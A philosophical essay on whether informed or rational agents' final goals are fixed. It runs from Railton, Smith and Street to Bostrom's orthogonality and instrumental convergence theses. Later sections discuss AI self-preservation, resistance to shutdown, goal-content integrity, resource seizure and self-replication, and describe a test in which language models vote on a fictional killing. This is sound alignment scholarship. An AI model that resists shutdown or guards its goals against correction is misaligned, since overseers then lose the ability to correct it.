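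The test applies to things people want for their own sake. A lighthouse keeper that loves the lit lamp might spend many quiet evenings picturing the bridge of a passing ship, where the crew watches the satellite display and nobody looks at the lamp. The love is rational if it survives any amount of this, and irrational if it fades.

A desire can survive full information just because it is hard to change. Brandt accepted that some desires people learn very early may resist any amount of information, and he counted them as rational. Sennett objects that this would make a compulsive eater's craving rational even when the eater knows all the dangers. He suggests that facts weaken irrational desires, create or strengthen rational ones, and have no effect on a third category of desires that are neither. The keeper's trained attachment could easily belong in this third category.

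Railton's account handles the compulsive eater better. An informed counterpart might feel the craving just as strongly and still want the actual eater to be rid of it. But that verdict depends on something else the counterpart wants, such as a long life, and the only justification for that want is that it survived full information. Railton accepts that some people, because of how they are made, may need unappealing things in order to flourish. We can still call a cruel desire morally bad, but we cannot assume that satisfying it would be bad for the person who has it.

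### Would informed agents agree?

Each agent might have a set of values that it would hold, or want itself to hold, if it were fully informed. The claim that this set would be the same for every agent is much stronger. Railton defends only the weaker claim, and expects people's interests to be alike only to the extent that the people and their situations are alike.

Michael Smith defended the stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that claims about what people have reason to do can be true only if the desires of all fully rational agents would converge, and that we have some grounds for confidence that they would. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, thinks Smith justified neither view adequately. If Smith was right about both, the danger to a sailor would give every agent in the keeper's position the same reason, whatever that agent cared about,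 and a highly intelligent machine that reasoned well enough would recognise that reason too.

Information alone would be unlikely to produce such agreement, and Smith's idea of full rationality requires more. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, explains that full rationality, for Smith, includes making one's desires systematically justifiable. Suppose a keeper wants to save the fishermen of its own village and the crew of the mail boat. It might find that a general desire to prevent drowning makes sense of both desires, and so come to care about strangers. Reasoning could therefore give an agent a new final goal, which Hume thought impossible. Smith was also encouraged that moral arguments have brought people to agree over time.

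Bernard Williams made the classic case for the opposite view. He argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from motivations the person already has. These include loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things as well as ordinary desires. Not every desire provides a reason, however. In Williams's example, someone who wants a gin and tonic is about to pour from a bottle that he thinks is gin but is actually petrol. He has no reason to drink what is in the bottle, because his desire to drink it rests on a false belief.

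Williams starts from the premise that a reason for someone to act must be able to explain that person's acting. Beliefs about danger or duty can explain what a person does only if they connect with something that moves the person, so a reason must connect with the person's existing motivations, at least through deliberation. On this view, if a keeper has no motivation from which it could come to care about strangers, the danger to a stranger gives it no reason to light the lamp. We cannot then accuse the keeper of faulty reasoning for leaving the lamp unlit, though we may call it callous.

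In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith treats Williams as another philosopher who bases reasons on idealised desires, but the two disagree about where deliberation leads. Williams's argument means that anyone who expects agents' values to converge has to explain how deliberation overcomes differences in their initial motivations, though it doesn't rule out that agents might all happen to reach the same values. Smith's main explanation is the demand that desires be systematic, but Hills denies that rational deliberation includes any such demand.

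### Pain on Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's best-known example of a strange desire is a test case for this dispute. A man cares in the usual way about the quality of his future experiences, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday, even though he knows what agony is like and isn't confused about the dates.

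Parfit thought the man was irrational, and most people at first agree. That reaction is a problem for anyone who thinks reason has nothing to do with final goals. But it does not yet establish convergence, because full information does not change the man's mind. If he is irrational, it must be because he violates some further requirement of reason.

The best candidate is probably a ban on arbitrary distinctions. Scientists reject a theory that makes a special exception for Tuesdays, so perhaps agents should reject such exceptions in their goals. But scientists prefer simple theories because they expect them to be true, or at least to predict well. If there is no independent truth about what to want, it is hard to see why agents should prefer simple goals. A moral realist can answer that there is such a truth, namely that pain matters equally on every day of the week. In that case the man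 is wrong about pain, and we no longer need to ask what he would want if informed.

Sharon Street, who also argues that evolution's influence on human values makes trouble for moral realism, defended the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street pointed out how odd the example becomes if his preferences change at the stroke of midnight. His earlier self plots to make sure that his Tuesday self suffers, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged. This conflict may be part of why we sense that something is wrong. If his indifference lasted through Tuesday, the conflict would disappear, but he would not mind the pain when it came, and it is less clear what he would be getting wrong.

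Street uses the term "ideally coherent eccentrics" for agents who are perfectly consistent but have values very unlike ours. One example is a Caligula who wants only to make others suffer and consistently pursues that aim. She concludes that what matters is contingent, because it depends on the values an agent starts with, and nothing guarantees that these will lead to values we would recognize. Such agents would be very unlike any human being, so our intuitions about people are a poor guide to whether these agents have made a mistake.

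The consistent Caligula seems to be the harder case for Smith. A demand for systematic desires may count against a special exception for Tuesdays, but an agent with only one final goal, like Caligula or a keeper that wants nothing except a lit lamp, already has perfectly unified desires. To bring such agents into agreement with everyone else, rationality would have to require some particular concern, such as concern for others, and the agreement would then come mostly from that requirement rather than from information or consistency.

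Smith no longer defends his original answer. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his earlier book gave the wrong account of how people can rationally criticise desires for things wanted for their own sake. He now looks for a better account in what it is to be an agent. That project may yet succeed, but in pursuing it he gives up the hope that convergence would follow from his earlier account of rational deliberation.

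### Knowing what every life is like

Even the weaker claim, that each agent has its own informed values, faces a difficulty. To compare possible lives, a counterpart has to know vividly what each would be like to live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument from Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) that no one could know all this at once, because what people know affects what their experiences are like. For example, a keeper that has never left its island might feel wonder at the first great liner to pass. A counterpart that vividly knew every harbour in the world could not feel that wonder, and if it forgot the harbours in order to do so, it would no longer be fully informed.

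The counterpart might instead live the lives in turn and compare them from memory. But someone who has gone on to live a worldly life may remember an earlier, innocent one as quaint or dull, and might have judged differently had the order been reversed. Don Loeb also worries that omniscience could leave the counterpart depressed, neurotic or mad, in which case it is hard to see why Lonnie should take its advice about his life.

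Railton anticipated some of this. He concedes that giving people information may disturb the interests we hope to discover, but points out that asking people what they prefer can also change their preferences. He thinks this calls for caution and a theory of the disturbance, but doesn't justify scepticism. He also suggests building up to the fully informed counterpart in small steps. We can say with some confidence what Lonnie would want if he learned what milk would do to him, then what he would want if he learned one more fact, and so on. This works only if the order in which he learns the facts doesn't affect the final result, which Railton calls a big "if". If several sets of wants came out equally good, Railton would accept that Lonnie has several equally good options.

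These replies are convincing for Lonnie's choice of drink, which one or two facts can settle without anyone knowing what every life is like. They are much less convincing for a choice between whole lives, which is where we would most want an informed counterpart's help.

### Choices that the facts do not make

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith long favoured the view that what is valuable for an agent depends on what an idealised version of that agent would value. His doubts concern the process that would turn the actual agent into the ideal one.

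Carlsmith first imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written the goal of making paperclips into its code. Information only helps Clippy make more paperclips. Anyone could learn what Clippy values by reading the code, without consulting an informed version of Clippy.

Human values are less tidy because people's desires, principles and loyalties conflict, and people also have wishes about which of their desires to keep. Idealization has to resolve these conflicts, as well as correct mistakes about how to get what one wants, to give a person a consistent set of values. Different ways of resolving the conflicts may give different results, and Carlsmith doubts that the facts single out one of them.

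One of his examples is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. Should her fully informed counterpart have read it? She now thinks of the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had opened her eyes. Even if she knows all this in advance, she still has to decide which reaction to trust.

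There seem to be three ways to choose an idealization procedure, and each has a problem. We could pick the best one without consulting the agent, but we would then have to justify value judgements such as preferring calm to passion or giving empathy and vivid imagination a special place. We could use the agent's present views about how to reflect, but these may conflict or be mistaken, and some people would happily keep their current beliefs and never learn anything more. Or we could use the views about reflection that the agent would have after idealization, but this is circular, and a process that brainwashed someone into loving paperclips could also leave that person grateful for it.

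A defender can hope that most reasonable procedures lead to roughly the same values. Failing that, partial agreement may be enough. Some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. Likewise, if none of Carlsmith's plausible idealised selves would devote a life to eating bricks, it would be a mistake for him to do so. Another reply is that the agent can take small steps, such as getting some sleep, checking the facts and talking to people who disagree, and approve each step before taking the next. Carlsmith accepts this as a sensible way to decide when to defer. It helps most early on, when it is obvious what would count as an improvement.

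Carlsmith concludes that an agent must create some of its values by choosing, and would have to even if every procedure gave the same result. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and the procedure that produced it. A follower of Railton can agree, but add that rejecting the villain would not change what is good for the friend. On that reading, the facts may determine what is good for an agent and still leave the agent to choose what to care about.

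### The keeper, fully informed

Suppose the lighthouse keeper receives all the relevant information. The satellite news removes the keeper's desire for a lit lamp if the lamp was only a means to something else, but gives it no reason to drop the desire if it valued the lit lamp for its own sake. Vivid exposure to the facts might still weaken that second kind of desire, but this psychological effect would not by itself show that the desire had been a mistake.

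Learning about its training might weaken the keeper's attachment, but a keeper that admired the predecessor may become more attached. Similarly, reflecting on a childhood in poverty may weaken one person's desire for wealth and strengthen another's.

Railton's counterpart says what the keeper should want or seek. Since there is too little oil to keep the lamp lit all winter, the counterpart would presumably not want the keeper to spend its days trying. Whether the keeper should also stop wishing for this depends on how the wish affects it. A harmless regret might stay, but the keeper would be better off without one that stopped it from making good use of the remaining oil.

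Information helps least when two final goals compete. Imagine that the keeper cares about the light for its own sake and also about sailors. The remaining oil can either keep the lamp burning for 100 nights or fuel a rescue boat for 20 trips, each of which saves one life. With full information, the keeper knows that saving a life means giving up five nights of light. If it would give up more than five nights for a life, it should fuel the boat. If it has never formed a view about how the two compare, it still has to decide how much each is worth.

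## How selection and self-maintenance shape values

Deliberation starts from things an agent already cares about. The lighthouse keeper can ask whether to keep its attachment to the lamp, but it has to judge that attachment by other values, which also came from somewhere. Much of what living things care about comes from natural selection. If selection, or the work of staying alive, determines what an agent cares about, then facts constrain its held values by causing them.

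### Stand-ins for death

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen observes that a dried-up river does nothing to refill itself, whereas a thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. Unlike the river, the animal is autopoietic, or self-producing. Its body constantly rebuilds its own parts, turning food into proteins and membranes and expelling the waste. If this process stops, the animal dies. Heylighen thinks value began with the difference between conditions that help this process and conditions that threaten it.

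An animal that could discover poison only by dying of it would not benefit from the discovery. Evolution has equipped organisms with what the psychologist Donald T. Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a harmful action before it can kill. Disgust at bitter food is an example:

1. Some berries are poisonous, and bitterness is a fairly good sign of poison.
2. Animals that swallow bitter berries die more often, so those that spit them out leave more offspring, which inherit the habit.
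3. Eventually almost every animal in the population finds bitter food disgusting, and disgust prevents meals that would once have been fatal.

Heylighen identifies the cell membrane as the earliest selector, which admits nutrients and keeps out toxins. Pain came later, and makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush. An animal that can picture the thorns avoids the bush without getting hurt. The newer mechanisms, which in people include social norms, work alongside the older ones and often conflict with them. For example, a hungry person on a diet may eat without restraint and remember the diet only afterwards. Heylighen therefore doubts that a single utility function could represent what an organism values.

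On this account, the facts about survival fix an animal's values only loosely. An animal that spits out a bitter berry may care about the taste and not about survival. Taste can also mislead it, since some sweet fruit is poisonous and selection removes only systematic mistakes. And because selection works on populations, it makes a taste for bitter berries rare, but an individual animal may still be born with one. Selection therefore doesn't constrain values in the strict sense of leaving an agent no alternative.

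### Language models and acquired preferences

Heylighen concludes that large language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting how it would continue, have no drive of this kind. They do not rebuild themselves. The staff and machinery of a data centre supply the electricity and cooling, and he argues that if these failed, the model would stop without trying to restore them. Its function is to produce answers for its users rather than to produce itself.

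Training gives a model preferences. The model learns patterns from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then reinforce the responses that people rate highly. Heylighen calls these preferences acquired, in contrast to an organism's inherent values. Because developers select models for usefulness, he expects the models to be too eager to please and sees no reason why they would want to dominate anyone.

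He is right that models lack one important source of a will to survive, since they have no metabolism and no ancestors that competed for food. But on his own account models absorb the values in human writing, and nearly all the people who wrote it wanted to stay alive. A model could pick up a preference for its own continuation just as it picks up a preference for fairness. It might also protect itself only to finish a task, which it cannot do after someone has switched it off. Researchers have to study a particular model's behaviour to find out whether it does either.

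Heylighen also advises against giving AI agents the power to copy themselves. If the copies varied, the agents that made the most copies would become the most common, whether or not they were useful to anybody, and they might compete with people for electricity. His reassurance about present models therefore depends largely on people still doing the selecting.

### Existence as the only final goal

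Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, makes the much stronger claim that a true agent is an autopoietic (self-producing) system whose only final goal is its own existence. Bruiger disagrees with the many AI researchers who treat self-preservation as an instrumental goal. They argue that a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. In Bruiger's view, a machine that is not an agent has no concept of its own existence and will not defend it unless someone tells it to, while an agent would treat the coffee as a request it could refuse.

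If Bruiger is right, the facts about what an agent is determine its final goal, and every agent has the same one. People who give their lives for others seem to refute this. Suppose a lighthouse keeper rows out to a wreck in a storm, gives the last place in the boat to a sailor, expecting to drown, and does. The keeper evidently wanted the sailor to live, and not as a means to the keeper's own survival.

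Bruiger accepts that people sometimes pursue goals contrary to their final goal as organisms, but replies that the needs of the body still motivate them very strongly. That is true of most people most of the time, but a claim about the *only* final goal must also be true of the keeper who drowned. The keeper chose to row out after weighing the danger, which is a very clear case of agency, so Bruiger could not easily reply that the keeper wasn't acting as a true agent. Bruiger could instead define "existence" to include that of the keeper's family, village or species, but then the goal is no longer the agent's own existence, and the claim loses most of its content.

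Evolutionary theory also gives reason to expect self-sacrifice. Selection favours traits that spread through reproduction, and survival matters only as far as it contributes to reproduction. A parent that dies saving several of its young may leave more descendants than one that saves itself. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, imagines that humans had evolved more like the social insects. They might then have felt an overwhelming pull towards the good of the community, and valued their own survival only as far as it was useful to others. Bruiger suggests in a footnote that replication need not count as a goal, because it is just a condition for metabolism to continue. However, the metabolism that continues after the parent dies is the offspring's.

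These accounts do not explain why anyone would die for a stranger. Heylighen's can accommodate such a sacrifice more easily than Bruiger's, because the many mechanisms that evolution has installed can overrule one another. A concern for others that evolved among relatives and companions may sometimes outweigh fear, even when the person in danger is a stranger. An agent's values could then have come from self-maintenance, even though the agent values other things more.

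### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post of April 2026, applies selection to advanced AI. Its author accepts that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips is possible, and does not expect intelligence to make machines kind. The disagreement with defenders of the orthogonality thesis is about which agents are likely to result from training, self-modification and competition. The argument has roughly four premises:

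1. Advanced agents will have rivals, and will keep modifying themselves.
2. A narrow goal is expensive to keep. An agent devoted to paperclips has to work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its understanding of physics changes. It also has to turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted, while its rivals accept them.
3. Intelligence is useful nearly everywhere, whereas a claw or a shell is useful only in a particular niche.
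4. Agents that value intelligence itself, together with keeping their options open and understanding more of the world, avoid the costs of a narrow goal.

The author concludes that such agents have a systematic advantage, so in the long run the values of the most capable agents will tend towards the growth of intelligence.

The idea that selection pushes values in this direction comes from the philosopher Nick Land. People usually think of survival, resources and greater ability as means to whatever an agent finally wants. Land holds that selection turns these means into ends, and that the highest of them is intelligence, because it improves all the others. The post finds some support for this in human history, where an urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the oldest light in the universe, and the desire for status has led to rockets and abstract mathematics.

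The argument is weakest where it moves from using intelligence to valuing it for its own sake. A paperclip maximiser can do science and gather resources for as long as it has rivals, and make its paperclips afterwards. The paper grants this, but replies that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up when it reflects on them or meets something unforeseen. How much difference this makes depends on what share of its resources an agent loses by keeping a narrow goal, which the paper does not estimate. If the share is tiny, a modest head start could easily outweigh the loss.

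Human history also fits awkwardly with a theory about the power of selection. The author mentions that people invent birth control and build monasteries, which shows that intelligent creatures can stop serving the ends that selection favoured. More intelligent creatures might move further from those ends, and selection would then be a poor guide to what they value.

To the author's credit, the post names five results that would count against its position or make it less reassuring:

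- More capable models keep the literal targets of their training, even when their picture of the world changes greatly.
- Systems that modify themselves protect the goals they inherited and do not drift towards expanding their options.
- In complex environments, agents with rigid and narrow goals routinely beat agents that pursue intelligence.
- Reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals in people or in AI systems.
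- A single agent secures a narrow goal before selection has time to act.

The third test bears most directly on the argument because it concerns who wins. The first two are less useful than they look. If models drifted away from their training targets, this would show only that goals are hard to preserve, since the models might have drifted towards almost anything.

### Ants, and an agent without rivals

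A reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* objected that ants are enormously successful without being clever. The reader argued that ants adapted well even though biological evolution is slow, whereas small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from their competitors. A huge and varied population of simple agents might therefore outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author answered that ants are not competing with humans to rule the universe, and that if they were, humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

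This answer narrows the original claim. Selection favours whatever persists and multiplies, and intelligence is only one way of doing that. It may well be the best way to win a contest for control of everything, but most successful organisms have never competed for that. Heylighen's warning about replicating AI agents supports the same conclusion as the ant example, since he fears that selection would reward the number of copies an agent makes.

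The author considers a second objection the crux. An agent with a foolish goal might gain a decisive lead and permanently disable all its rivals. The author thinks even this agent would need intelligence to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its descendants. That is plausible, but it gives the agent a reason to want intelligence only as a means. Competition was supposed to turn the means into an end by eliminating agents that valued something else, but here no rivals are left to replace this one. Its descendants might drift apart and begin to compete, but an agent that foresaw this would have every reason to prevent it.

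### Street's Darwinian dilemma

So far selection has explained why agents hold certain values. Street asks what this means for the truth of those values. She argues against realism about value, which she defines as the view that some evaluative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes.

Street starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people judge to be good. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to protect their own lives and owe more to their own children than to strangers. Creatures inclined to think the opposite would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that certain responses are called for, such as helping another chimpanzee that has helped them. In Street's view, selection shaped simple inclinations like these rather than finished moral beliefs, and the inclinations then influenced the judgements people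 formed through culture and reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that killing another man's children was called for.

Realists must say whether this influence is related to the independent truths they believe in. If it is not, selection has pushed our value judgements around as wind and tide push a drifting boat, which could reach Bermuda only by extraordinary luck. Most of those judgements would then probably be false, a conclusion Street thinks is too sceptical to accept.

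People can reflect on their inclinations and reject some of them, and Street agrees that such reflection has changed human values a great deal. But Street points out that we can assess one value judgement only by relying on others. If selection distorted all our value judgements, the ones we rely on to check the rest are also suspect.

The realist may say that selection led our ancestors *towards* the truth, perhaps because those who could recognise what they had reason to do were more likely to survive. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with another. The judgement that we ought to help those who have helped us links a situation to a useful response, much as a Venus flytrap closes when an insect lands on it. The link promotes reproduction by getting people to cooperate, whether or not the judgement is true. Street argues that this explanation is clearer, assumes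 less and better accounts for the particular judgements people make.

She thinks the dilemma supports the view behind her example of the consistent Caligula, that what matters depends on the values an agent starts with. On this view, it is no coincidence that people's values are often correct, because those values help determine what is correct.

### A third factor

The main realist reply is that some third factor explains why the value judgements that helped our ancestors also tend to be true, even though selection did not favour them because they were true. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, proposes such an explanation, which assumes that survival is good. Selection gave people a tendency to approve of what helps them survive. If survival is good, then much of what they approve of is good too, although their ancestors did not have to detect that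 it was good.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune argues that evolution caused people to enjoy food, company and the welfare of their children, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them harder and left more offspring. People then came to judge that what they enjoyed was good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, these judgements are usually true. If pleasure is not usually good, nor pain usually bad, then many of our value judgements are false regardless of how they arose. Skarsaune thinks realists can accept both conditionals without first proving that pleasure is good.

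Critics can object that this reply assumes a value judgement, when the question was whether we can trust such judgements. By Street's reasoning, our confidence that pleasure or survival is good is itself a product of selection. Realists can answer that every defence of a human faculty has to assume something. We cannot show that eyesight is reliable, for example, without relying on our senses at some point. This answer shows that realism is consistent with what we know about evolution, but it provides no independent evidence that our values are correct. A philosopher among Street's lion-like humans could assume that killing a rival's children is good, and explain in the same way why selection had led his people to the truth.

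Skarsaune's version is less open to this parody, since the value of pleasure does not seem specific to one species. But it also covers less, because it concerns what is good *for* the person who feels the pleasure and leaves open what anyone owes to other people. Skarsaune accepts that selection may have misled us about returning harm for harm or favouring our own group, for example, but argues that these tendencies are weaker, because whole moral traditions have rejected some of them. Even so, moral disputes are very often about how to treat other people, and the reply helps least with those.

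### Debunking and the values of AI

Arguments like Street's are called debunking arguments because they use the origin of a belief to take away its support. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

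Dale and Saad ask what such arguments mean for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on an appropriate set of values. If an argument debunked all human values at once, developers would not know which values to choose. Telling the system to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is, would not help, because that decision would also rest on a suspect value judgement. Dale and Saad consider arguments this broad the least plausible, but narrower ones could still affect the choice. For example, if people disregard the preferences of digital minds only because their ancestors had no opportunity to cooperate with such minds, developers would have less reason to leave those preferences out.

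Giving AI systems whatever values people prefer, which might seem safer, would not necessarily avoid debunking arguments. People may also prefer that their values stand up to the evidence, including evidence about where those values came from, and a system that followed this preference would have to consider such arguments.

An AI system could also apply these arguments to itself. Its position is much like that of the lighthouse keeper who learns about the training, except that the system's trainers are products of evolution. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could keep a highly capable system from finding this out. A system that noticed gaps in its information might even infer that the missing arguments were good. If it first encountered the arguments after its release, its values might change when nobody was testing for it. Training it to give in to every debunking argument would be no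 better, since such arguments are easy to invent.

Dale and Saad recommend that AI systems err toward changing their values too little in response to arguments. They reason that responding badly to one argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding correctly would not make a dangerous system safe. They also want people to be able to correct the system later. This caution makes sense when the system's starting values are tolerable. If those values contain a serious error, such as contempt for a whole class of minds, a system that is slow to change will keep acting on the error until someone corrects it.

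Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with very different outlooks, which can act only when a large share of the members agree. They describe a small test with three copies of a language model, fine-tuned as a utilitarian, a believer in strict duties and a defender of common sense. The experimenters present made-up evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected to any moral truth. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. The parliament passes the test if even one member votes against the killing.

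The hope is that an argument that misleads one member will not mislead the others. Three copies of one model may be too similar for that, since they share most of their training and perhaps the same weaknesses. Dale and Saad also admit that doing nothing is not always safe, for instance when a system is driving on a motorway.

### Likely values and justified ones

Knowing what causes agents' values helps us predict them, but we also need a premise about what is good to show which of them are justified.

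Suppose the keeper's predecessor trained keepers to love the lamp after reading the records of a hundred shipwrecks. The attachment then came from someone responding to a real danger. But this counts in its favour only if saving sailors is good, and the history of the training does not establish that. If the predecessor instead did it for a bribe from an oil merchant, the keeper cannot defend the attachment by appealing to the predecessor's judgement, but the lamp may still be worth tending.

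*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* suggests that a universe of growing intelligence could contain a great deal of value, even if humans no longer had a central place in it. That may be so, but the outcome of a competition between machines would not be evidence for it. People could expect certain machines to win and still think the losers had cared about better things.

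## Whether intelligence leaves final goals free

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible for intelligent agents, so it could be true even if competition made some goals rare. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states it this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Almost every combination of the two describes an agent that could in principle exist. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine might have far more of this skill than any person and still want only to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi. If an agent whose only final goal was to keep a lamp lit became more intelligent, it would get better at keeping the lamp lit, and its goal would stay the same.

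The weak form of the thesis is that for almost any final goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. The strong form adds that building such an agent is no harder than the goal itself requires. Some goals require more ability than others. An agent that wants to cure every disease, for example, needs to know a lot of biology. But if the strong form is true, engineers who could build a brilliant agent that wants to save sailors could just as easily build one that wants to drown them. The weak form could be true and the strong form false if, for example, every practical way of producing intelligence also tended to produce kindness.

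### Arguments that such agents could exist

Bostrom's main argument is that an intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate would support this, but Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs moved it to do, or it might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Engineers might also build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

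In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for the weak form in more detail. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong asks us to imagine a similar agent designing a practical AI to pursue its goal. If it could succeed, an intelligent agent with that goal could exist in our universe, even though its designer could not. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goals the designer would fail, and that a determined human society with a million years to try would fail too.

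This challenges opponents but doesn't prove much by itself, since they can reply that no such design exists. Armstrong's argument about oracles is harder to rebut. He defines an oracle as a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose someone with a strange goal asks an oracle which available action would best achieve it, and then takes that action. Together, the person and the oracle form a highly capable system with that strange goal. To reject this argument, an opponent would have to explain why accurate predictions should become unavailable whenever the person asking for them has the wrong goal.

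Armstrong claims only that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals of agents that people could build, not that he has proved the thesis for every such agent. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that this wording suggests high intelligence is about equally likely to go with any goal, which arguments about possibility cannot establish. It adds that Armstrong argues only against the extreme view that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. The objection is fair, because intelligent agents could have almost any goal and still be much more likely to have some goals than others.

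### How strong the exceptions are

Bostrom wrote "more or less any" goal because he accepted some exceptions, which he called weak constraints:

- A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for very complex motivations.
- An agent may have a goal only if the goal is connected to how it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A lamp timer with the words "save all sailors" stored in its memory does not want to save anyone.
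- An intelligent agent that can modify itself, and urgently wants to be stupid, might not stay intelligent for long.

In *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, Lincoln Cannon (2012) replies that the first and third constraints are strong. Innumerable purposes are too complex for any given agent to have. Innumerable purposes also undermine the agents that pursue them, directly or indirectly, and an agent with such a purpose cannot continue as it is. He is unsure whether he understands the second constraint.

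Cannon is right about the numbers, but it matters more which goals the constraints exclude. The first constraint applies mainly to simple agents, and it loosens as agents become more intelligent. The third constraint limits how long certain agents last. For example, a keeper that wants to burn down the lighthouse with itself inside could be highly intelligent until it succeeds. Cannon's point matters if the question is which goals intelligent agents will have after many years, and there it supports the argument that selection shapes values. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if we take it literally, and he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for it to handle. But none of these exceptions rules out counting sand, making paperclips or keeping a lamp lit.

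### Why an agent would protect its goals

Even if intelligence reveals little about an agent's final goals, it may still be possible to predict some of what a superintelligent agent would do. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes survival, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A lighthouse keeper that wants the lamp lit next winter has reason to survive until then, collect oil and improve the burner. It would have similar reasons if it wanted to save sailors instead.

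Even a modest final goal can lead an agent to want a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking takes nothing away from anything else the AI cares about, it has no reason to stop. An agent with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore compete with people for the resources they need.

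Bostrom also lists goal-content integrity, meaning that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goals. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) explains why by imagining a paperclip maximiser that wonders whether it should care about ecosystems instead. It hasn't yet changed its goal, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching to ecosystems would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

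The reason is not absolute, and Bostrom describes four situations in which an agent might change its own final goals:

- Others can inspect its goals, and it would win their trust by coming to value keeping its promises for its own sake.
- Others care what its goals are, and it wants to please or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal system costs more to store than that part is likely to be worth.

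Häggström adds a case of blackmail, in which a more powerful AI orders the paperclip maximiser to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will create and maintain 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. The maximiser obeys because that produces more paperclips.

In each of these cases, the agent changes its goals because of something it already wants. Discovering that a goal is morally bad would give it a reason to change that goal only if it already cared about having good goals, or if moral knowledge could motivate it directly.

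### From moral truth to moral machines

Some philosophers think that moral knowledge does motivate directly. If so, there may be a simple argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would be moral:

1. Some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths.
3. Necessarily, an agent that sincerely judges that it morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.
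4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent would be motivated to do what it morally ought to do.

The third premise is a strong version of motivational internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected. Externalists hold that a person can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it. Häggström calls the combination of assumptions needed to make a superintelligence act morally the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds but does not rule it out.

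**Are there moral truths?** *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism. Multiplying these figures would overestimate the share who hold both views because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

The moral truth might also be bad for people. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, a moral superintelligence might turn all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once proposed a compromise for this case: nearly all of the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure, but people would keep the Milky Way.

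**Would intelligence discover them?** Bostrom suggests that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack some other faculty that moral understanding requires. Dung discusses an opposing argument from Peter Railton, who cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. If they do, a highly intelligent machine would probably acquire moral understanding while learning other things.

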